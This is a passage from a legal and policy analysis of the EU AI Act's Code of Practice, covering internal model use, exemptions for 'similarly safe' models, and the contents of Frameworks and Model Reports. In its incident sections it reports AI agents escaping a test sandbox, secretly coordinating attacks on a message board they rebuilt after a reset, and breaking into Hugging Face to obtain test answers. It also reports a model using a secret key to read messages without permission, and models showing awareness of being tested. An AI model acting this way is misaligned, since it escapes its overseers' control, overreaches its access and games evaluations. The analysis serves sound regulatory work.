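These rules are hardest to apply when a company uses a model it hasn't released. Such use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there. A company probably has to complete the full assessment and Model Report before it lets an unreleased model decide which users' accounts to close, but it can probably wait if its researchers use the model only to design experiments.

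The case of a model that writes most of the code for a chatbot already on sale is less clear. The company could argue that the model isn't essential because its programmers could do the same work more slowly. That argument gets weaker as the company depends more on the model.

Even when internal use doesn't count as placing the model on the market, the light tests still apply, because Measure 1.2 covers the whole lifecycle. Measure 4.2 also allows a company to use a model only if the risks are acceptable, and the Chapter's definition of "use" includes the company's own use. But Measure 1.2 doesn't require a full assessment until the model is about to be released, which may be months after internal use starts. A company can probably best reconcile the two measures by judging the risks of internal use on its light tests and earlier assessments, and testing further where that evidence is insufficient,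 though a company in a hurry could decide that the light tests are enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can do damage before it is released, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws when an agent used an unknown flaw to get from the test environment onto the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test answers. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that this was a warning shot on two of the four specified risks, presumably loss of control and cyber offence.

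In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters relays earlier signs of trouble that two OpenAI employees recounted at a security conference in August. Agents had turned a program that distributes code inside OpenAI into a message board, where they shared attack methods that worked. OpenAI discovered the board, reset it and fixed the flaws that had allowed it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the attacks that followed eventually reached Hugging Face.

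If the Chapter applied to these models, it required light tests at whatever trigger points OpenAI had chosen, but no full assessment before the test began. The discovery of the first message board plausibly revealed a near miss, since agents had already found ways around their restrictions and could have harmed an outsider. OpenAI then had good reason to ask whether its Framework was still adequate and whether the risks of continuing were acceptable. Two days is too short for a proper review but enough time to stop a running model.

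The deadline for reporting the attack was probably five days, because breaking into another company's systems is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, so the first report would have been due by 25 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI informed them before the incident became public. That briefing would satisfy Measure 9.3 only if it contained the required facts.

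The attack also mattered for other companies, since a serious incident involving a "similar model" can require them to update their own Model Reports. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The rule should prompt this kind of search, because companies tend to test similar models in similar ways.

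### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

By October 2026, the AI Office was demanding details from both companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

Küsters thinks the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and he reads the duty in Article 55 as covering only models already on the market. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his reading, since it excludes models used for research or development before they are placed on the market.

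A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. A second argument, which seems weaker, is that the exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real systems. But OpenAI planned a closed test, and the exception more naturally describes tests that a company deliberately runs in the outside world. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concludes that this incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

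A stronger argument relies on the Commission's definition of a model. If the research model came from the same pre-training run as one that OpenAI already sold in the EU, the two are legally one model, which was already on the market. Another possible argument concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the models involved. That entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence, but if it is right and Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would have had a duty to report Sol's part in the attack.

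It would be much harder to argue that the Act covers a research model that came from a separate training run and acted alone. The Commission can point out that companies must notify it of a model before training ends, so some duties clearly begin before release. But that doesn't establish a duty to report incidents. The guidelines also aren't binding on the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

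OpenAI's signature on the Code doesn't settle whether the Code covers an unreleased research model. Where the Chapter uses a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails, so if the model isn't a general-purpose model under the Act, it isn't one under the Code. Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which sounds broad enough to include a test before release, but it doesn't change that definition.

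Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or guidance on Article 55, how companies should report incidents that happen during testing. The case for this is strong because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, often with safeguards switched off.

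## Reduced assessment for models that are similarly safe or safer

A company that sells a very capable model often also sells smaller, cheaper ones. Appendix 2 of the Chapter lets the company do less work to assess a model that is no more dangerous than one it can already treat as acceptably safe. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), SaferAI founder Campos illustrates the purpose with Anthropic's Claude models. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, most of the effort will go into Opus.

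### The conditions

The company needs a "safe reference model" for the comparison. A model can serve as one for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It reached the EU market before the Chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company making the comparison can see enough of the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
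- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

- After identifying the risks, the company foresees no materially different scenario for how the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
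- No known difference between the models, for instance in their tools or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk in a material way, and there is no other good reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

The benchmarks may be light-weight, but the company must run them under Measure 3.2, so they must meet the Appendix 3 standards for elicitation and validity. A model therefore shouldn't qualify as similarly safe or safer because it scored low by refusing to answer. The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

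A model counts as similarly safe or safer only "with regard to a systemic risk", so it can qualify for biological weapons risk but not for cyber offence. According to the Chapter's glossary, the comparison is also between individual versions of models. If the company adds a tool or removes a filter, the new version must qualify separately.

### What the company may skip

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
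|---|---|
| Independent external evaluations before release | For each risk where the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk where the model qualifies |
| Six-monthly updates of the Model Report | Only if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | If the model qualifies, presumably for every identified risk |
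| Public summary of the Framework | Only if all the company's models qualify |

The rule on summaries of Model Reports doesn't mention individual risks. But a model counts as similarly safe or safer only for a particular risk, so a company whose model qualifies for one risk presumably still has to publish information about the others.

The company's other obligations still apply. It must identify the risks, write scenarios, run its own evaluations, estimate each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. It must also have safeguards, monitor the model after release and write a Model Report, which it must update if something undermines the case for release. In the report, it must justify its claim that both models meet their conditions and explain why no external evaluator took part.

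Campos therefore goes somewhat further than the text when he predicts "very few specific things to do" for Haiku and Sonnet. Appendix 2 gives his view some support by referring to "exemptions and/or reductions", although the Chapter spells out only exemptions. The reductions may come from the general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A company could reasonably run fewer of its own tests on a small model, but it would struggle to justify running none.

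If a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, it and its reference model both count as "similar models" under the glossary, so a serious incident involving the reference model can require the company to update its report on the new one.

### A model that qualifies for one risk and fails for another

Suppose a provider has fully assessed a large model and wants to sell a smaller one that had extra training on programming tasks. It chooses two 1,000-task benchmarks for each risk. For tests of that size, the difference between two scores has a 95 per cent margin of error of at most 4.4 points. The provider adds a safety margin of 2 points because its staff have had a year to learn how to get the best performance from the large model and only a month with the small one.

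| Benchmark | Large model | Small model | Difference | Difference plus both margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN: laboratory problems | 62% | 54% | −8 | −1.6 |
| CBRN: toxicology | 48% | 41% | −7 | −0.6 |
| Cyber: finding software flaws | 57% | 48% | −9 | −2.6 |
| Cyber: breaking into networks | 44% | 46% | +2 | +8.4 |

If the other conditions hold, the small model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It does not qualify for cyber offence, because it has to pass on every relevant benchmark and it may be considerably better than the large model at breaking into networks. The provider therefore needs external evaluators only for cyber offence. If the small model is among the provider's most capable, the six-monthly updates also apply, because failing for one risk is enough to lose that exemption.

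A 2-point lead shouldn't be dismissed just because it is within the 4.4-point margin of error. Otherwise, a test with fewer tasks and a bigger margin would make it easier to qualify, which can't be the intention. The Chapter allows only a "negligible" margin. With 10,000 tasks, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.4 points, and with a 2-point lead the small model could still be up to 3.4 points ahead.

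The provider would do better to argue that the gain is too minor to matter. It would then have to explain why criminals could do little more with a model that breaks into a few more networks out of every hundred.

### A chain of small increases

The allowance for minor gains becomes a problem if a provider uses it repeatedly. For example, a provider's fully assessed model might break into 40 per cent of its test networks. Each successor breaks into 2 percentage points more, and the provider uses each one as the reference model for the next. The fifth successor breaks into 50 per cent of the networks, and no external evaluator has tested any of the five for cyber offence.

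The provider's own tiers limit this problem because the provider must apply its acceptance criteria to every model. If Tier 3 begins at 50 per cent, as in the earlier example, the fifth successor needs the Tier 3 safeguards. But the provider would depend entirely on its own tests to notice that the model had reached Tier 3.

It isn't clear whether the Chapter allows such a chain. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 describes the work that a company may skip as "parts of" that assessment. One reading is that a model hasn't completed the assessment if the company skipped external evaluation, so it can't serve as a reference. The opposite reading is also reasonable, because the exemption is part of the evaluation rules, and a company that uses it has done everything those rules require.

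Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which supports the stricter reading. A provider could avoid the dispute by comparing each successor with the last model that outsiders tested.

### Reference models from before the Code

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference model even if nobody assessed it under the Code. Its provider has until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so for two years a company can skip external evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an older one that had no external evaluation. The drafters presumably thought that a model the public had already used without disaster was an acceptable baseline. Without these older models, there would have been no reference models at first.

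A model may count as a safe reference largely because of its safeguards, which makes it harder to compare new models with it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, notes that Anthropic took a precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and determined that the model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk. Anthropic added corresponding safeguards, so there may be no reasonable grounds to call the risk unacceptable. But a new model with the same biology scores and weaker filters shouldn't qualify as similarly safe or safer.

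Old reference models are useful mainly for small or cheap models, since new frontier models will usually score higher than they do. By 2027, a model no more capable than those of mid-2025 may not have "high-impact capabilities", in which case its provider might do better to contest its classification under the Act.

### A rival's open model

A company without a suitable model of its own might want to use a competitor's downloadable model. The Chapter assumes that a company can see enough of a model if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the parameters (the numbers the model learns in training). A download supplies the parameters but often not the training data or the developer's test results. The company can still argue that it sees enough, but it needs a wider safety margin.

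A provider that uses a competitor's model as its reference may find it harder to show that the model was assessed. If the model was released after the Code, the AI Office must have received a Model Report for it, which competitors generally can't read in full. A developer that hasn't signed the Code may never have written one. Open models released before July 2025 are therefore the easiest to use as references, because they need no report.

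The version of the reference model also matters. Other people can remove an open model's safeguards with a little extra training, and almost any filtered product would look safe compared with the altered copy. But nobody has found that copy's risks acceptable, and the ease of making it is also a reason to doubt whether the original is a safe reference. The requirement that the reference model's risks be found acceptable is the main difference from the marginal-risk clauses discussed earlier, which let a company point to a rival's model because it is dangerous.

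### Equal scores, new tools

Suppose a provider fully assesses a chatbot and then lets it run commands on a computer. The underlying model is unchanged and gives the same answers to multiple-choice questions about hacking, but it still shouldn't qualify as similarly safe or safer for cyber offence. The chatbot could previously advise a criminal who attacked a hospital, and now it may be able to carry out the attack itself, which is a materially different scenario.

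The equal scores are probably also misleading. Appendix 3 requires tests to match the model's expected use, so the provider should have run benchmarks in which the model could use its new tools. For biological risks, the same version might still qualify, at least if it can't order laboratory supplies or control equipment.

### When the reference model loses its status

A reference model can stop being safe, for example because users find a way around its filters. When that happens, a company that relied on it has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. If the reference model lost its status on 1 March 2027, the company would have until 1 September to arrange external evaluations, give outside evaluators access and publish any required summaries.

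Six months should be enough, since a public call for evaluators and a typical evaluation together take about eight working weeks. But the company can't always use the full six months. If the trick that defeats the reference model's filters also works on the new model, the new model's risks may be unacceptable, in which case Measure 4.2 bars the company from continuing to sell it as it is.

The repair period is less reassuring for a chain of models. If the company takes six months to discover that the second model can't qualify as a reference without the first, the third model arguably loses its reference only then, which starts another six months. A competitor whose model is used as a reference also has no duty under Appendix 2 to warn the companies that rely on it.

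### The separate exemption from security measures

Commitment 6, on protecting a model from theft and unauthorised access, has an exemption that is easy to confuse with this one. The Commitment 6 exemption applies if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

| | Similarly safe or safer (Appendix 2) | Weaker than an open model (Commitment 6) |
|---|---|---|
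| Scope of the comparison | One risk at a time | Capabilities in general |
| Must the other model be acceptably safe? | Yes | No |
| Are equal capabilities enough? | Yes | No |
| What the company may skip | External checks, regular updates, public summaries | All of Commitment 6 |

A model can be exempt from external evaluation without being exempt from the security measures, and vice versa. A smaller version of a closed flagship model may be similarly safe to the flagship but more capable than every open model, so its provider still has to protect it from theft. If a model is less capable than a dangerous open model, its provider can skip the security measures but still needs external evaluators, because the open model isn't a safe reference.

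The Chapter doesn't explain how to rank models with different strengths. If a model is worse than an open one at everything except virology, a thief interested in biological weapons would still have a reason to steal it, so the exemption shouldn't apply. The comparison also ignores propensities. This is reasonable for human thieves, who mostly care about what a stolen model can do, but less so for a model that might copy itself out of the company's servers, since a weaker model could be more inclined to try.

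The exemption expands whenever someone releases a stronger open model. Similarly, a company's security duties for a model end once it makes the parameters public.

### Savings and blind spots

Appendix 2 can greatly reduce the amount of external evaluation a provider needs. A provider with three models and only the four specified risks would need twelve external evaluations, or 240 business days of testing at 20 days each. If the two smaller models qualified as similarly safe or safer for every risk, the provider would need four evaluations, or 80 days.

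Hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, according to estimates cited in a statement published with the Chapter and included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. There may not be enough evaluators for all of them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that expert assessors were few and that external assessment should be optional, and encouraged only if, among other conditions, a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones. The final Code made external assessment mandatory but kept a similar comparison as grounds for exemption.

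Hugging Face, otherwise critical of the third draft, welcomed its attempt to avoid duplicated effort on models derived from other models. Paying external evaluators to test a slightly smaller copy of a model they recently tested would achieve little.

Appendix 2 is less clearly helpful to small firms. A large developer can use its own models as references and is assumed under the Chapter to have sufficient visibility into them. A firm developing its first model has no such references and must rely on open models or on a competitor willing to share a great deal of information. Small and medium-sized firms can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations and may write shorter Model Reports, but they must meet the same conditions as larger firms for a model to qualify as similarly safe or safer.

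The strongest objection is that whether anyone else gets to test the model depends on the company's own tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that giving external evaluators more access makes their tests more rigorous and helps reduce the number of dangerous capabilities that go undetected. If a company overlooks such a capability, the resulting low score can also exempt it from the check most likely to reveal the mistake. The paper concedes that more access could strain companies' staff. It also reports that evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, so an exemption may do less harm than it would if external testing worked well.

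Lightweight benchmarks are a weak basis for deciding that a model is similarly safe or safer. If the reference model had a perfect score on a hacking test, its successor could not score higher, even if it was much better at hacking. A provider would have to replace a test that no longer distinguished between models, and the AI Office could cite the requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks to insist on this.

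Under Appendix 2, a good result on light tests removes scrutiny, so an error in them matters more than it does elsewhere in the Chapter, where light tests can lead only to more scrutiny. For example, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out, Measure 1.2 calls for more extensive evaluations depending on the results of lighter ones. The Appendix 2 exemption is easiest to defend for a smaller model from the same family, with the same tools and safeguards and clearly lower scores, and hardest to defend for a new flagship whose provider calls its gains minor.

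Outsiders can't easily tell how often signatories rely on the exemption. Signatories justify each use to the AI Office in the Model Report, and they don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies for every risk. METR's template has a separate section on similarly safe or safer models, which suggests that METR expected companies to want the exemption, but this isn't evidence that any company has used it.

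## The Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report

A company that signs the Chapter gives the AI Office two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company handles systemic risk in general. The Safety and Security Model Report covers one model and explains the decision to go ahead with it, but a company can cover several models in one report if their assessments can't be understood separately.

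Companies write two other documents that are easy to confuse with the Framework and the Model Report. A system card is a public document that a developer issues when it launches a model, with contents largely of its own choosing. The Model Documentation Form comes from the Code's Transparency Chapter, which also covers models without systemic risk. The form is mainly useful to firms that build products on a model. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the provider must give these firms certain information unprompted, and must normally answer justified requests for more within 14 days. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to the Safety and Security Chapter.

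### What the Framework must contain

Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of the company's processes, plus:

- its trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons;
- its acceptance criteria, including its tiers, with reasons;
- an outline of the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimates of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed, and by what process;
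- who is responsible for systemic risk;
- how it updates the Framework, including how it determines that an update is final.

Under the item on outsiders, if a company would delay a launch at a government agency's request, the AI Office should be able to learn that from the Framework. The item does not require the company to let outsiders influence its decisions.

### What the Model Report must contain

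The report first describes the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, how people use it, and how its versions differ (Measure 7.1). The company must disclose whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before a user's request. With this specification, the AI Office can tell, for example, whether a model explains how to make a toxin because its training failed or because the company chose to allow such answers.

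Under Measure 7.2, a provider that decides to proceed must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In the earlier hacking example, the provider could name two such conditions: a better test puts the model's adjusted score at 50 per cent, or the share of attack requests that its filters stop falls below 90 per cent. Either event would then be a reason to update the report. A vague condition such as "a major change in circumstances" would be hard for the AI Office to hold the provider to.

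Measure 7.3 requires the company to report its risk estimates and all relevant test results, explain how it ran and scored each test, and compare the scores with human performance where it can. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities. It must describe its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and the time and access it gave its testers.

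For each relevant test, the company must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. The AI Office can use these to check whether the company has interpreted a score correctly. If the model cheated in 20 per cent of its attempts, five samples would have about a 67 per cent chance of including at least one instance of cheating. If it cheated in 2 per cent, the chance would be under 10 per cent, and the AI Office would need 149 samples for a 95 per cent chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must in any case supply transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

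The company must also outline its plans for the next six months, including how it will develop the model further, how later models may differ and which new safeguards it intends to add.

Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, but it doesn't have to endorse them. Under Measure 7.5, the company also reports developments that affect the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, or reasoning that people find harder to read. A technique that made it practical to train large models across many scattered computers, for instance, would matter to the AI Office even if the company's own model was harmless.

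### Who sees what

| Document | AI Office | Firms building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text | No special access | Summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | Full text, unless national security law requires redactions | No special access | Summary, if necessary |
| Detailed records (Measure 10.1) | On request | No special access | No access |
| Model Documentation Form | On request | Relevant parts | Only if the company chooses |
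| System card | Full text | Full text | Full text |

The company gives the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it. The Act's confidentiality rules protect both the Framework and the Model Report.

The exception for national security law applies to the Model Report but not to the Framework. It could matter most for nuclear risks, where a company may have tested its model against classified information that it can't legally share with a foreign regulator.

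The records under Measure 10.1 are more detailed than the Model Report in some respects. The report needs only a high-level description of the model's architecture, while the records include a detailed one, as well as a detailed description of how the model fits into the products built around it. The company must also be able to show how it made its key decisions and why it chose a particular method. It doesn't have to keep the evidence for these decisions and choices in one place, so the AI Office may have to wait while the company assembles it.

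### The argument over public summaries

Measure 10.2 requires public summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies may also remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

There is a reasonable case for this limit. None of the four duties in Article 55(1) mentions the public, and *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, had urged the drafters not to go significantly beyond the Act. Publishing which attacks got past a model's filters could help other attackers. A company may also describe its doubts more frankly to a regulator bound by confidentiality than to its competitors and their lawyers.

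The main argument against the limit is that outsiders find mistakes. If only the AI Office reads a report, nobody else can point out that a test was too easy. Firms that build on the model also need to know which dangers the developer has left for them to handle. And the developer first judges whether publication is necessary, although it has the most to lose from an embarrassing summary. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* warns that the final round of drafting, which focused on model providers, may have weakened the standard, though this criticism is about the Code in general rather than this clause.

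Measure 10.2 calls for a published summary "if necessary", and the better reading is that a company with a new frontier model should normally publish one. The measure exempts models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. That exemption would have little purpose if companies could usually decide that a summary was unnecessary.

The summary of a Model Report only has to describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level. The company can keep private the conditions that would invalidate its justification for releasing the model. Outsiders would need this information most to notice that the justification no longer held.

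### OpenAI's framework against Measure 1.1

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' public documents with the Code's third draft. For each measure, it collects relevant passages from the frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies. This method can show that a company has addressed a subject, but not that it has done enough.

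OpenAI published its own account, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The account cites OpenAI's system cards, outside testers, risk frameworks and Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, but it is too general to check against individual measures. For a fuller explanation, OpenAI refers customers to a document it published on 28 May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), that document applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations.

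OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework, so the full version may include details that the summary omits.

| Required by Measure 1.1 | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|
| Trigger points | Thin: two examples, an updated model and a suspected change in risk |
| Acceptance criteria and tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control; none for manipulation |
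| Safeguards for each tier | Thin: general descriptions, not matched to tiers |
| Estimates of when models will pass the next tier | Absent |
| Outside influence on decisions | Partly present: experts may advise, but the role of governments in the final decision is unclear |
| Responsibilities | Present in outline: the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for the EU |
| Updates | Present, except for whose approval makes an update final |

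The missing tiers for manipulation are the most serious gap. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three specified risks, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) had already reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing before it. That is partly right for campaigns spread over many accounts, but the tiers are still mandatory, and monitoring a model's users can't inform decisions the company makes before release. The full version probably has the same gap, because OpenAI is describing the state of its research, not just what it chose to publish.

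The summary also leaves Astra in the top cyber tier, whose definition closely follows that of Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The CBRN tiers define thresholds only for biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, and neither of its example trigger points is a fixed point in training. METR's template, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), shows that a public document can be more specific. It provides for trigger points throughout development, safeguards for each tier and estimates of when the company may reach higher tiers.

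A smaller difference concerns the six-monthly updates to the Model Report. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" every six months, and would not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities had not materially changed. The Code's exception also requires that the model's propensities and affordances have stayed the same. A model with new tools but the same underlying capabilities could therefore go without an update under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's.

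The summary is stricter than the older Preparedness Framework in one respect, because it sets a far lower threshold for severe harm. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI presents these figures as examples, so they don't rule out action on smaller harms.

### Astra's system card against the Model Report

OpenAI treats the Model Report and the system card as separate documents. Astra's system card, published on 3 September 2026, contains far more detail on some tests than a summary under Measure 10.2 would need.

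| Model Report item | What Astra's card provides | What the public can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Model description (7.1) | A short account of data and training; comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol | The description of the architecture given to the AI Office |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Risk ratings and the safeguards behind the release | The safety margins and defeating conditions given to the AI Office |
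| Test results (7.3) | Scores, methods and some human baselines | Whether the AI Office received further results, and what the random samples show |
| Future plans (7.3) | Some intended work on monitoring | The six-month plan |
| External reports (7.4) | OpenAI's summaries of outside findings | Whether the AI Office received full reports |
| Risk landscape (7.5) | Findings on how readable Astra's reasoning is | Whether OpenAI reported new training techniques |

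The biology results are a good example of useful detail. On 60 questions about the practical difficulties of creating biological threats, Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. But it refused many questions or answered them only in part. OpenAI counted these as correct to get a cautious upper limit of 90 per cent, which is above the baseline. A reader can't tell how many of the 16 additional questions Astra could have answered correctly. The Model Report should make this clearer, because it must describe the risk when the model's capabilities are fully elicited.

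The card also includes transcripts and case descriptions, but these can't replace a random sample. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, four of which the card describes. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission. The four cases illustrate what can go wrong, but because OpenAI chose them, readers can't use them to tell whether the monitor missed others.

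The card is unusually open about the limits of its outside testing. Apollo Research had three days to test the model, far fewer than the 20 business days the Chapter gives as an example, and could see the model's chains of thought on two of those three days. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported limited time and could not complete some of its planned tests.

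Three days would be hard to defend if Apollo's work were the only external evaluation of loss-of-control risk, but the card doesn't show that OpenAI relied on Apollo to meet the Code's requirement. The Model Report has to explain the choice of evaluators and describe their access, unless the evaluators give the AI Office that information themselves.

OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that they are aligned. This comes close to naming a defeating condition, but the passage gives no figure for the limit. If the Model Report gives one, the AI Office can tell when OpenAI has crossed it, while outsiders have to trust the company.

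The card contains almost exactly the kind of information the Chapter suggests for Measure 7.5. The UK institute found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than its predecessor's and contained unclear phrases more often. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of about 31 minutes on mathematics problems, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI is fairly confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. The card's account of training doesn't describe the architecture, so readers can't check this, but the AI Office can ask for a detailed description under Measure 10.1.

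The six-month plan is the hardest part for outsiders to judge. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later, it added one on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. If OpenAI was already planning these when it released Astra, the plan in the Model Report should have given the AI Office some idea of what was coming. Always-on agents may also change how people use the model enough to require a new assessment. OpenAI could argue that dots use abilities it had already assessed, and the AI Office can check this against the report it received in September.

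## How much each provider decides for itself

The Framework and the Model Report record a company's judgements about systemic risk. The Chapter prescribes how the company reaches and explains those judgements, but leaves much of their substance to the company.

| Decision | What the Chapter fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks beyond the four specified ones | A structured search across five types of risk | Which of them are systemic |
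| Scenarios | Every identified risk needs some | How many, and how detailed |
| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins and which safeguards it requires |
| Safety margin | Three kinds of uncertainty to cover | How large it is |
| Trigger points | Lighter tests throughout the model's life | When to run them |
| Going ahead | Only if the risks are acceptable | Whether they are acceptable |

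The choice of further risks matters most for fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the four specified risks hardly refer to those rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation.

Prović, who works at the AI Office, considers the Code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary commitments because it specifies what companies must test, when, and how they must document it. But she notes that it doesn't say which safety mitigations to use. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) is more critical and finds too little guidance on turning the requirements into effective risk management. It slightly overstates those requirements by including quantitative risk indicators. The Chapter accepts qualitative risk estimates, which leaves providers even more to decide and so strengthens the criticism.

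### What "appropriate" requires

Most of these decisions have to be "appropriate". The Chapter's glossary defines that word together with two related standards:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Best practice | What providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, technology and governance, ahead of what providers already accept as best practice |
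| Appropriate | "Suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative |

Suppose nine of ten providers give their models five attempts at each hacking task, and all ten regard this as the best available test. The tenth then develops a method that reveals abilities the other providers' tests miss. Five attempts may still be best practice for a while, but the new method is the state of the art. Measure 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations, so the other nine have to improve theirs to match.

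The other providers would have more freedom if the tenth had instead found a better way to choose trigger points, because these only need to be appropriate, as do scenarios, tiers, safety margins and safety mitigations. The Chapter requires the state of the art mainly for evaluating models and for modelling and estimating risk. Article 55 of the Act has a similar emphasis, using the phrase for model evaluation protocols and tools.

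A test that can't detect the danger isn't "appropriate", even if every provider uses it. Samwald and colleagues write in recital (a) that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A simple test would probably be enough for a model that fails even beginners' hacking exercises, but it would not be enough for one that solves half of the expert exercises.

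The standards help much less with setting the level of a threshold, and the glossary has no entry for "acceptable". One testing method can be more advanced than another, but there is no forefront of research on how many ransomware attacks a year European hospitals should accept. The Framework as a whole must be state of the art, and a regulator could use this requirement to insist on well-founded tiers. That would improve the reasons for a tier but would not determine where it should begin.

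Another weakness of "best practice" is that it depends on what the providers themselves accept. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers, and none can normally read another's full Framework. If they all adopted small safety margins, a small margin could become best practice. The main protection would then be the requirement that a margin be suitable.

Carey (2025) makes a broader version of this criticism in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. That seems right about the level of acceptable risk, but it is less true of the Chapter's rules on who must manage the risk, which are unusually exact.

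### Commitment 8 as a contrast

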